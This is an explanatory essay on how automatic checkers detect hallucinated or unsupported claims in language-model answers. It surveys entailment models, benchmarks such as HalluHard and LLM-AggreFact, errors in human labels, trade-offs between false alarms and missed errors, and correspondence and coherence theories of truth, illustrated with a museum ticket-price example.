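The early checkers relied on entailment models, which researchers had trained on pairs of short sentences to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. These models did badly when the first "sentence" was a whole news article. SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022, therefore cut both texts into sentences and compared every sentence *d*<sub>*i*</sub> of the document with every sentence *a*<sub>*j*</sub> of the summary. In its simplest version, it scores a summary as

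the average over *j* of the maximum over *i* of *e*(*d*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where *e* is the entailment model's score for the pair. Each summary sentence thus gets credit for the one document sentence that supports it best. If the leaflet gives the price and the discount in separate sentences, no single sentence entails 108 euros, and even a perfect entailment model will give that claim a low score.

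AlignScore (Zha and colleagues, 2023) reduced the problem by comparing each sentence of the answer with larger chunks of the source, about 350 tokens long. It keeps the best match for each sentence and averages the scores. It was also trained on a much broader set of data, 4.7 million examples adapted from seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase detection. The price and the discount would normally fall into one chunk, but AlignScore still can't combine facts from distant parts of a report.

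Tang, Laban and Durrett designed the training data for MiniCheck (2024) to teach a small model to combine facts. In one of their two methods, a large language model breaks a claim into simple facts and, for each fact, writes two sentences that support it only when taken together. It then writes a document containing all of these sentences as an example of a supported claim, and rewrites the document without one of them as an example of an unsupported claim. For the 108 euros, one sentence might give the price and the other the discount. A document without the discount looks nearly the same but no longer supports the total, so a model can't learn to judge support by similar wording. The other method deletes sentences from real news articles to see which facts lose their support.

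The labels come from the way the examples are built, so the method needs no human annotators. According to *FaithLens*, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck is about as good as GPT-4o. But MiniCheck returns only a verdict, so a user who disagrees can't see where the claim went wrong.

FaithLens, a model with 8 billion parameters, adds an explanation to its verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning and explanations for its training examples. The researchers discarded an example if the large model's verdict disagreed with the existing label, or if its explanation didn't raise the small model's confidence in the correct verdict. Filtering by label favors easy examples, so they also checked each example against a varied set of test cases and kept it only if it helped with at least half of them.

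In a second round of training, FaithLens earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an ordinary small model to the correct verdict. A bare assertion such as "the document does not support this" might earn the second reward, so the reward doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies the error. FaithLens scored higher on average than GPT-5.2 and o3 across twelve test sets, eleven of them from the LLM-AggreFact collection.

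Instead of training a checker, a developer can give a large language model the document and the claim, and instruct it to judge whether the document supports the claim. This is slower and more expensive, but the developer can change the definition of support by editing the instruction. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge, a system that also gives the judging model examples of errors that human annotators have marked.

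Some evaluators use a panel of models as judges, partly because a model may score answers that resemble its own too highly. Google DeepMind's benchmark FACTS Grounding, for instance, averaged the verdicts of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when it launched in 2024. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. In practice, judges make many of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller, and a panel of three costs three times as much to run as one judge.

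### HalluHard

HalluHard (February 2026) applies the whole procedure to three-turn conversations in which the model chooses its own sources. Of its 950 opening questions, 250 each are about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 are about programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with between 5 and 30. After the model's first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

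To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the first three fields and all 200 programming questions. They drew five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. Fixing the number prevents a model from improving its score by writing short, cautious answers with few claims.

For each claim, GPT-5-mini searches the web for the cited work and decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, up to a limit of five searches. The system downloads full web pages and PDFs, cuts them into blocks, and selects about 1,500 words that best match the claim. The judge then gives two verdicts:

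1. Reference: does the cited work exist, and are all the details in the citation correct?
2. Content: does the work fully support what the model wrote about it?

A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check. One model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, the set of questions that Oumi later used, and wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The reference was correct, but the content failed because SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. If the judge can't open a source, it does not penalize the model.

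The table gives the hallucination rate in percent for some of the models. For programming, the rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or installation command.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
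| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the best result, 30%, which is half its rate without search. These averages combine shares of claims with shares of whole answers. In the three fields where the judge checked individual claims, search reduced Opus's rate from 71% to 31%. In programming, search made Opus slightly worse.

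HalluHard counts a true statement as a hallucination if its citation gives the wrong page number, but does not count a false statement as one if its source supports it.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate verdicts on the reference and the content. Under the judge's instructions, the content fails automatically if the reference fails, because there is no verified source to compare it with. The last column is an estimate, based on this rule, of how often a model misdescribed a work it had cited correctly.

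| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Content errors among correct references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 64% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

With search, both models nearly always cite a real work, but GPT-5.2 misdescribes about half of the works it cites and Opus about a quarter. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Opus more often cited encyclopedias, which are easier to read and to summarize correctly. Opus's lower error rate may be partly due to its easier sources.

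In the three fields with citations, errors became more frequent as the conversation went on. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, errors became less frequent, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting, though a medium setting did worse than a low one. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. In a separate test with short questions about artworks and papers, models often declined to answer when the item was invented but guessed when it was real and obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess.

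### How far the judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Fan and colleagues compared the students' verdicts with those of three automatic judges. SAFE, the oldest of the three, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
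|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

HalluHard's judge did best on content, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. Some of its advantage over SAFE came from reading full texts. In one case, a claim about particle physics cited a long review article. SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts didn't contain the relevant passage, while HalluHard's judge found the passage and accepted it.

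The judge also extracted claims more thoroughly than the students. It found 128, including seven that one or both of them had missed, and only one was a mistake.

Most disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected a reference that a student had accepted, because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a description of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample questions for physics teachers that are not in the book. The OpenAI model accepted the description on the grounds that the questions were examples consistent with the book's advice, and the students also accepted it. The judge can also be too lenient. It accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that a model had attributed to a court opinion, but a human checker found no such rule in the opinion.

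That last case comes from a second test, in which one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer saw the judge's decision first, which may have raised the agreement. With 14% disagreement on content, the judge can't reliably rank two models with similar scores, but the disagreement is too small to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

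### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known running comparison, from the RAG software company Vectara, uses a simpler method. Models summarize articles, and Vectara's own checker, HHEM, gives each summary a single score between 0 and 1. Summaries scoring below 0.5 count as hallucinated. HHEM doesn't split summaries into claims, so the published rate follows the strict rule, and longer summaries have more chances to fail.

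In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are technically demanding, such as a manual for an electronic chip. The models must use only the information in the article, draw no inferences, and keep the summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. Articles that a model declines to summarize don't count toward its hallucination rate. Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized, which helps show when a model keeps its rate low by refusing difficult ones.

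At the launch of the new version, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were also above 10%. In October 2026, the rates for the newest models of four laboratories ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. On HalluHard, by contrast, the more capable models in a family made fewer errors. The ban on inference may explain some of the difference. A model that read the museum's leaflet and wrote that twelve adults pay 108 euros would be right but would break the instructions.

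The judge on this leaderboard is itself an automatic checker, and its mistakes enter every rate. Let *t* be the true share of bad summaries, *q* the share of these that the checker catches, and *f* the share of good summaries that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

*r* = *qt* + *f*(1 − *t*).

If the checker catches 80% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, a reported rate of 19.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 19%. A reported rate of 6.5% would correspond to a true rate of only 2%, because most of the flagged summaries would be good. The lower a model's reported rate, the larger the share of it that may come from wrongly flagged summaries, so the order of the leading models is the least certain part of the ranking.

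## Where entailment-based checking fails

Most automatic checkers estimate textual entailment, which depends on what readers would infer, and readers disagree. Measuring how often Vectara's checker is wrong therefore requires comparing its verdicts with people's. Logical entailment needs no such comparison, because a proof or a counterexample settles each case.

### What follows and what readers infer

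In the first shared test of textual entailment, held in 2005, annotators were to accept a claim even if the inference was only very probable (*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, 2020). Related guidelines in the survey count a claim as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true", and they allow common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO. The 2005 annotators also ignored tense, so "an adult ticket cost 12 euros" would support "an adult ticket costs 12 euros".

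*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) separates several relations that are called entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference would hold whatever "tall" and "thin" meant. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only if the words keep their usual meanings, so a solver would need the extra premise that no thin person is overweight. Other inferences are implicatures, which the wording only suggests. For example, "Some of the galleries are open" suggests that others are closed, but it would still be true if all of them were open.

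Unlike logical entailment, textual entailment can also be overturned by new information. A conclusion that follows logically from some premises still follows when more are added, but readers revise their inferences. They would infer from the museum's leaflet that twelve adults pay 108 euros, and would change their minds if the next page listed a compulsory cloakroom fee. A checker that sees only one page may therefore correctly report what a reader of that page would infer and still give a verdict that a reader of both pages would reject.

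Later studies have not kept to the 2005 standard. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) told its annotators to choose "entailment" only if the claim is "definitely true given the premise". By that standard, a careful annotator could decline to mark the 108 euros as entailed, since the leaflet doesn't rule out other charges. A checker trained on labels that follow one standard and tested on labels that follow the other would lose points even if all its answers were correct by the standard it had learned.

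People also disagree when they have the same instructions. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that adding annotators did not remove the disagreement, and that random error around one true label could not explain it, according to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026). A later dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each item. If 60 of them are "entailment" and 40 are "neutral", a majority vote gives "entailment" and hides the split.

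Some of this disagreement may come from annotators' stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes profiles of two annotators, written by a language model. One annotator chose "neutral" whenever a claim needed an inference beyond the text, while the other accepted plausible, direct inferences. These profiles are modest evidence about the annotators, but they fit the finding that adding annotators doesn't produce agreement.

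### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

The main public test of checkers, LLM-AggreFact, combines eleven sets of human labels. Its test portion has 29,320 claims, each paired with a document that may or may not support it. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50. The leaderboard averages the scores for the eleven sets, so a set with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

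The table combines the scores collected in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) with those reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026).

| System | Average of the eleven sets | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | 60.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 59.2 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 60.0 |

The top score has therefore risen by only about two points since MiniCheck-7B. Scores have hardly changed on ExpertQA, where experts wrote the questions and labeled the claims in the answers. Every leading system scores near 60 on it, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

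GauntletScore puts questions about each part of a claim to two fast commercial models. Unless both confidently rate the claim as supported, it also asks a slower, more capable model, and it counts a contradiction only if two models report it. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells the system, but they froze it before the test and published its verdict on every claim. They also warn against reading much into small gaps. The 95% interval for their average score runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes the next-best system's score. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the slower model with a single instruction scored 79.6 and the whole system scored 80.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

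The two fast models confidently agreed that a claim was supported in about 20% of cases, and the human label matched in 98.7% of those. The low average therefore comes from the remaining, harder claims, where either the checkers or the human labels could be wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from fourteen collections, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. When a verdict differed from the human label, another model assessed whether the explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 suspicious examples, and two of the researchers examined each one.

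The reviewers found that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous. The model was clearly mistaken in only the other 68. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to side with it. Even with the same explanation, they initially agreed with each other only 52% of the time.

The researchers sorted the ambiguous examples by the main cause of the doubt:

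| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The statement gives a person's full name, and the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 30% | A bookmaker called its tweet "a joke" and said it meant no offense, and the statement calls this an apology |
| Knowledge | 20% | A document lists the phonetic symbol for a consonant, and the statement describes it as the Spanish *ñ* |
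| Numerical | 10% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 3% | |

Stricter rules don't necessarily help with such cases. One rule in GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. The rule rejected 107 claims that people had labeled supported and 29 that they had labeled unsupported.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck's macro F1 score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but it fell from second place to fifth because the large models' scores rose more. OpenAI's o1, for instance, went from 72.7 to 85.4. The procedure may favor such models, since it examined only labels that conflicted with the outputs of other large language models. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but models with similar training may produce similar outputs.

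Giving a model nine worked examples nearly always improved its score, and o1 then achieved the best result, 88.7. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples show how to handle borderline cases better than an instruction can. If so, a checker partly learns from them the standard that a particular group of annotators applied.

### Summaries with one false sentence

Many benchmarks have only one human label for a whole summary. Annotators are supposed to apply the strict rule, but a tired one may approve a summary that is mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested for this by having five open models judge each sentence separately, then measuring whether the minimum or the mean of the sentence scores correlates better with the human label. If the models approve two sentences of three, the minimum, which is the score under the strict rule, is 0, and the mean is 0.67.

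Suppose that every summary has *M* sentences, that each is supported with probability *p* independently of the others, and that both the models and the annotators make no mistakes. The minimum then matches the human label exactly, a correlation of 1. The squared correlation of the mean is

*M p*<sup>*M*−1</sup> / (1 + *p* + … + *p*<sup>*M*−1</sup>),

which is always below 1. For three sentences and *p* = 0.9, the correlation is 0.95. So if the mean does as well as the minimum, the annotators are not applying the strict rule.

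The test works only if the judging models are accurate enough. If they wrongly flag one of three sentences, the minimum score falls from 1 to 0 but the mean falls only to 0.67, so the models' mistakes can also make the mean look better than the minimum. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, for the test to work on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the models can misjudge at most 17.5% of sentences.

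The mean did better for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. This is weaker evidence than it appears. One of the two consistent results comes from HaluEval, whose "faithful" summaries are the ones published with the articles, so no annotator approved them. The other comes from a mixed collection in which 54% of the sampled sentences were fragments too unclear to label. On AggreFact-CNN, the models' estimated error rates were 12 to 16%, below the limit, but all five margins of error extend above it.

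A manual audit gives more direct evidence. An annotator compared the source with sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful". Excluding HaluEval, 37 of the 51 sentences were unsupported. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but in the source the manager was six games from winning the title. Some errors were trivial, such as a leftover website prompt to click for more football news. On AggreFact-CNN, only 2% of the "faithful" summaries had a sentence that all five models flagged, so obvious errors of this kind are rare there.

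Errors within a single sentence can go unnoticed in the same way. The researchers split sentences that people had approved into smaller claims and examined 20 sentences in which all five models rejected at least one claim. Nine of the 20 contained a real error. One sentence reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source said only that "the ayes have it", which means that a majority voted in favor.

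### Are the labels or the checkers to blame?

A flawless checker would score about 89% on the 1,749 examples, by a rough estimate from Seo and colleagues' figures. It would disagree with the 117 wrong labels and, if it matched half of the labels on ambiguous examples, with about 80 more. The best systems on LLM-AggreFact score 79.5, about 20 points short of perfect. On this estimate, faulty and debatable labels account for roughly half of the shortfall.

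The true share could be larger or smaller. Seo and colleagues warn that their error rate does not apply to the full collections, because they first removed about 42% of the original examples. Most of these were statements that cannot be verified on their own, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." LLM-AggreFact still contains such statements. They also never inspected labels that all four models agreed with, some of which must be wrong. But reviewers who had read a persuasive explanation may have judged some correct labels to be wrong.

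For ExpertQA, the labels are probably the main problem. Of 100 examples with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, Seo and colleagues set aside 14 as ambiguous, and the number labeled unsupported fell from 50 to 29. On the remaining 86, most of the larger models had macro F1 scores between 76 and 84. Macro F1 is a different measure, and the sample is small and filtered, but these results suggest that a score near 60 reflects ExpertQA more than the checkers.

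The checkers still make many mistakes of their own. In nearly half of the 68 clear model errors, the model missed a detail in the statement, and in more than a third it misread the evidence. Some improvements also appear without any change to the labels. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its fast models alone caught 21.

### What a verdict is worth

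Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, but most claims in a chatbot's answers are supported. Suppose a checker accepts 89% of supported claims and rejects 67% of unsupported ones, roughly the rates of GauntletScore's two fast models. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the checker rejects 67 of them, along with 99 supported claims.

- It flags 67 of the 100 unsupported claims, and 99 of the 900 supported ones. Only 40% of its 166 flags are right.
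- It passes 834 claims, of which 33 are unsupported, or 4%.

In general, let *u* be the share of unsupported claims, *k* the share of supported claims that the checker keeps, and *c* the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The share of passed claims that are in fact supported is

*k*(1 − *u*) / [*k*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *c*)*u*].

Of the 834 claims that pass the check, 801 (96%) are supported. If errors are independent, an answer whose twenty claims all pass has a 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or about 45%, chance of being fully supported, compared with 12% without the checker. But only about 3% of twenty-claim answers pass on every claim, and the checker rejects nine out of ten fully supported ones.

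Unsupported claims usually cluster in certain answers, which makes a long answer that passes more trustworthy than this calculation suggests. The results also depend heavily on how often the chatbot makes errors.

| Unsupported claims before checking | Flags that are right | Unsupported among passed claims | Twenty-claim answers fully supported if all claims pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 14% | 5% |
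| 10% | 40% | 4% | 45% |
| 2% | 11% | 0.8% | 86% |

As a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If a museum's chatbot makes few mistakes, staff would spend most of their review time on correct answers and may begin to ignore the warnings.

RAGTruth, the largest set in LLM-AggreFact, shows the same trade-off with real labels. About 8% of its 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore has a higher balanced accuracy there than one of its fast models alone, 87.8 against 85.8. The published rates imply that it misses about 117 unsupported claims, compared with 268 for the fast model, but rejects about 2,280 supported claims, roughly twice as many as the fast model. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, and the leaderboard score uses a fixed weighting of the two.

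### Facts from several passages

Seo and colleagues found that small checkers are weakest when they have to combine facts. On HoVer, where a claim depends on several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored 74.9 and o1 with worked examples scored 85.3. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

Training can close part of the gap. Seo and colleagues had a language model take a fact from a Wikipedia page, such as that computers execute programs, and ask a related question, such as what a program is. The model answered from another page, then repeated the process to build a chain of facts with their sources. Finally, it wrote a statement that required the whole chain to support it. To create unsupported examples, the researchers removed some of the pages or altered a detail. Adding this material to the training of an 8-billion-parameter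 checker raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, without lowering its scores elsewhere.

A large model given all the relevant passages still does better. For sums and explicit rules, a solver could combine the facts without error if the translation into formulas is correct. Neither approach helps if the system failed to retrieve one of the passages.

### What an answer leaves out

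Entailment-based checking doesn't detect omissions. Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot what twelve adults pay, and it replies only, "An adult ticket costs 12 euros." The leaflet supports the reply, but the visitor will expect to pay 144 euros because the chatbot left out the group discount. A better entailment model wouldn't catch this, because if a document entails every claim in an answer, it still entails the remaining claims after some are deleted.

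Some checkers pass incomplete answers by design. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) instructs its models to count an incomplete answer as faithful if it is grounded in the context. This rule is sensible for finding invented material, but it makes a pass no evidence that the user got the information they needed.

Selective quotation can mislead in the same way. If two of fifty visitors praised the café and the rest complained, a chatbot could quote the two favorable comments accurately and still give the impression that most visitors liked it.

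A developer can catch many omissions by reversing the check. Someone lists the facts that a good answer must contain, here the price and the discount, and the checker tests whether the answer entails each one. The short reply above entails one of the two. Writing the list is hard because a leaflet contains many facts, and which ones matter depends on the question. A museum can write these lists once for its twenty most common questions, but not for everything visitors might ask.

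An ordinary entailment check can catch a missing qualification, such as when the source says children enter free on Sundays and the output says only that children enter free. People also miss such omissions. Zhang and colleagues found in their audit that annotators had approved a sentence that presented certain concentrations as general, although the source gave them for two laboratory systems.

### Claims that change when a program splits them

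Splitting an answer into claims can remove the words that connect them. "The museum raised its prices because the roof was leaking" might become "The museum raised its prices" and "The roof was leaking". A document could support both claims without linking them, and the unsupported explanation would pass. The opposite error, flagging a supported answer, occurs when a program shortens "If children come on a Sunday, they enter free" to "Children enter free" and then finds no support for the shorter claim.

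Entailment can test whether a sentence was split correctly. The original sentence should entail every part, and the parts together should entail the original. The Sunday example fails the first condition and the leaking roof example fails the second. This test doesn't need the source, but the checker that applies it can still make mistakes. A simpler precaution is to check the whole sentence as well as its parts.

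GauntletScore's results show why developers split claims despite the risk. On AggreFact-CNN, it was right in 15 cases where one of its fast models was wrong. In eight of those, it was right because it checked the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. But on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71% of supported claims, while the fast model accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents inspect a sample of the errors. Most of GauntletScore's own mistakes came from being too strict, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase or failing to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

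### Support on another page

A checker that receives the page with the ticket price but not the one with the discount will flag "twelve adults pay 108 euros", even though the museum's documents support it. A reader who sees the flag may wrongly conclude that the chatbot invented the figure.

Bergeron and colleagues distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims it leaves open. In one of their examples, the document reports that Apple's shares reached a record after strong international sales, and the claim credits demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets, which the document doesn't mention. Their checker labels both kinds of claim "hallucinated", and LLM-AggreFact also combines them under a single label.

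Labeling contradicted claims separately from those the passage leaves open solves much of the problem. A contradiction is a good reason to correct the answer, while an open claim is a reason to search further. If the search finds nothing, the system can report that the claim does not appear in the documents it searched, which is accurate and much weaker than calling the claim false. A longer search uses more resources and may turn up a document that is itself wrong. LLM-AggreFact supplies the text for every claim, so its scores don't measure how well a checker searches.

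### Reasoning and false alarms

Letting a checker reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate, but can make it less useful when false alarms are a serious problem. Chegini and colleagues tested this on six sets of questions, where each question came with a context and an answer that might contain unsupported material. Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, judged 83.0% of the answers correctly with reasoning and 71.9% without. With reasoning, however, it also raised false alarms on 17.3% of the faithful answers.

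A developer can reduce false alarms by flagging only the answers that the checking model scores as most likely to be unsupported. When Chegini and colleagues set the cutoff so that Lynx-8B flagged at most 1% of faithful answers, it caught 35.4% of unfaithful answers when it used reasoning and 46.5% when it did not.

The likely cause is overconfidence. Without reasoning, the model gave many of its mistaken verdicts moderate probabilities, so a stricter cutoff removed them. With reasoning, it gave its mistakes probabilities almost as high as those it gave its correct verdicts. In a related experiment on screening prompts for unsafe content, the probability one model gave to a harmless prompt being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

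Of 1,000 answers, 100 of them unfaithful, the usual cutoff with reasoning would flag about 239, and 35% of those flags would be right. The strict cutoff without reasoning would flag about 55, and 84% of those flags would be right, but it would miss more than half of the unfaithful answers. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of faithful answers, the version with reasoning again did slightly better.

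The effect of reasoning also depends on the material. On questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B rarely raised a false alarm, and at the 1% cutoff it caught 71% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 27% without. Averaging the model's scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79%. Averaging also avoided most of the loss on other sets, but it requires running the checker twice.

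## Why factual truth needs something outside the text

A checker with a perfect score on LLM-AggreFact would still approve the museum chatbot's answer of 108 euros, because the 2023 leaflet supports it. The checker can detect that the price is out of date only if it has information about what the ticket desk charges now.

### One leaflet, two situations

Suppose that the museum has kept its 2023 prices, so twelve adults pay 108 euros. Now suppose instead that it has raised the adult price to 14 euros, so they pay 126. In both situations a checker receives the same leaflet, the same question and the same answer, "108 euros". The argument that it cannot establish the truth has three steps:

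1. A checker that sees only text returns a verdict that depends only on that text.
2. If the text does not settle a claim, two situations can share the text and differ on whether the claim is true.
3. The checker returns the same verdict in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

The checker can avoid the mistake by replying "cannot tell", but that leaves the claim unsettled. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the checker approves the answer with probability *a*, it errs with probability 1 − *a* where the price stayed the same and with probability *a* where the price went up. These probabilities add up to 1, so the checker is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations.

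More text narrows the range of possible situations. A checker that has the museum's website as well as the leaflet can rule out any situation in which the website would read differently, but it can't rule out one in which the museum raised its price and forgot to update the site. What the checker's model learned in training also counts as text, so the example must then involve a price rise after training ended.

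Premise 2 covers only claims that could be either true or false given the same text. It excludes "The leaflet gives an adult price of 12 euros", which is true in every situation that contains this leaflet, and 12 × 12 = 144, which is true in every situation. A checker can also settle from the texts alone whether the leaflet supports an answer and whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, because neither can change while the texts stay the same. A valid argument from an outdated price therefore passes the check for validity.

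Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to the model that writes the answer. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question has the same probabilities of reporting and declining in both cases. It therefore can't do the right thing with probability at least 1 − *ε* in each case when *ε* is below one half, because reporting and declining exclude each other and their probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − *ε*), which is more than 1.

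Adding judges does not solve the problem if each judge reads only what the previous one passed on, because no judge has more information than the first. Mason and Anand exempt from this limit a judge that returns to the original source or looks up the study. Fact-checkers also mostly read texts, but they can look for records made independently of the answer.

### Truth as correspondence and truth as coherence

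In this argument, the price at the desk is separate from statements about it. This fits the correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true because of how it relates to reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea to Aristotle, for whom a man's sitting underlies the statement "He is sitting".

According to the main rival, the coherence theory, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. If that set were the claims in the leaflet, 108 euros would be the true price, and the checker would have made no mistake.

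Coherence theorists restrict which set of propositions a true proposition must cohere with. In 1907 Bertrand Russell objected that almost any proposition coheres with some set. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. Defenders of the theory reply that the relevant propositions are ones that people believe, and nobody believes a set in which Austen was hanged. Some mean the largest consistent set of current beliefs, others what people would believe once they had inquired as far as they could, and others the beliefs of an all-knowing being.

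None of these sets is in the leaflet. The museum's cashiers believe that a ticket costs 14 euros, but a checker that has only the leaflet cannot determine that. Their beliefs could differ while the leaflet stayed the same, just as the price could. The argument therefore also holds under a coherence theory, so someone building a checker doesn't have to decide which theory is right. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that the usual division between the two theories needs rethinking.

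In 1939, Brand Blanshard defended the coherence theory of truth by arguing that truth must be coherence because we test beliefs by their coherence. If truth were correspondence with facts, he reasoned, nothing would guarantee that a coherent set of beliefs matched the facts, so coherence could not be the test. Nicholas Rescher answered that this follows only if coherence is an infallible test. Truth can still be correspondence if the test usually works, which is all that most developers hope for.

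### When agreement is evidence

A museum is more likely to print "12 euros" on a leaflet if tickets cost 12 euros, so the leaflet is evidence of the price but not proof. Much recent research looks for similar evidence in the output of language models. An answer might be more likely to be true if a model gives it repeatedly or if several models agree on it.

Philosophers have examined the same hope in theories of justification, which concern when a person has good reason to believe something. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The standard reply, called the isolation objection, is that if coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, it is unclear why it should be any guide to the world outside them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most leading coherentists respond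 by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations. In the museum's case, that would mean giving special weight to what someone saw at the desk.

In 1946 C. I. Lewis described witnesses who are individually unreliable but independently tell the same story. There are so many false stories they could have told that their agreement is strong evidence for this one. Let *A* be the story and *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> the two reports of it. If the witnesses are independent, in the sense that once we know whether *A* is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other, then

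odds of *A* after both reports = odds of *A* before × *r*<sub>1</sub> × *r*<sub>2</sub>,

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *P*(*E*<sub>*i*</sub> | *A*) / *P*(*E*<sub>*i*</sub> | not-*A*).

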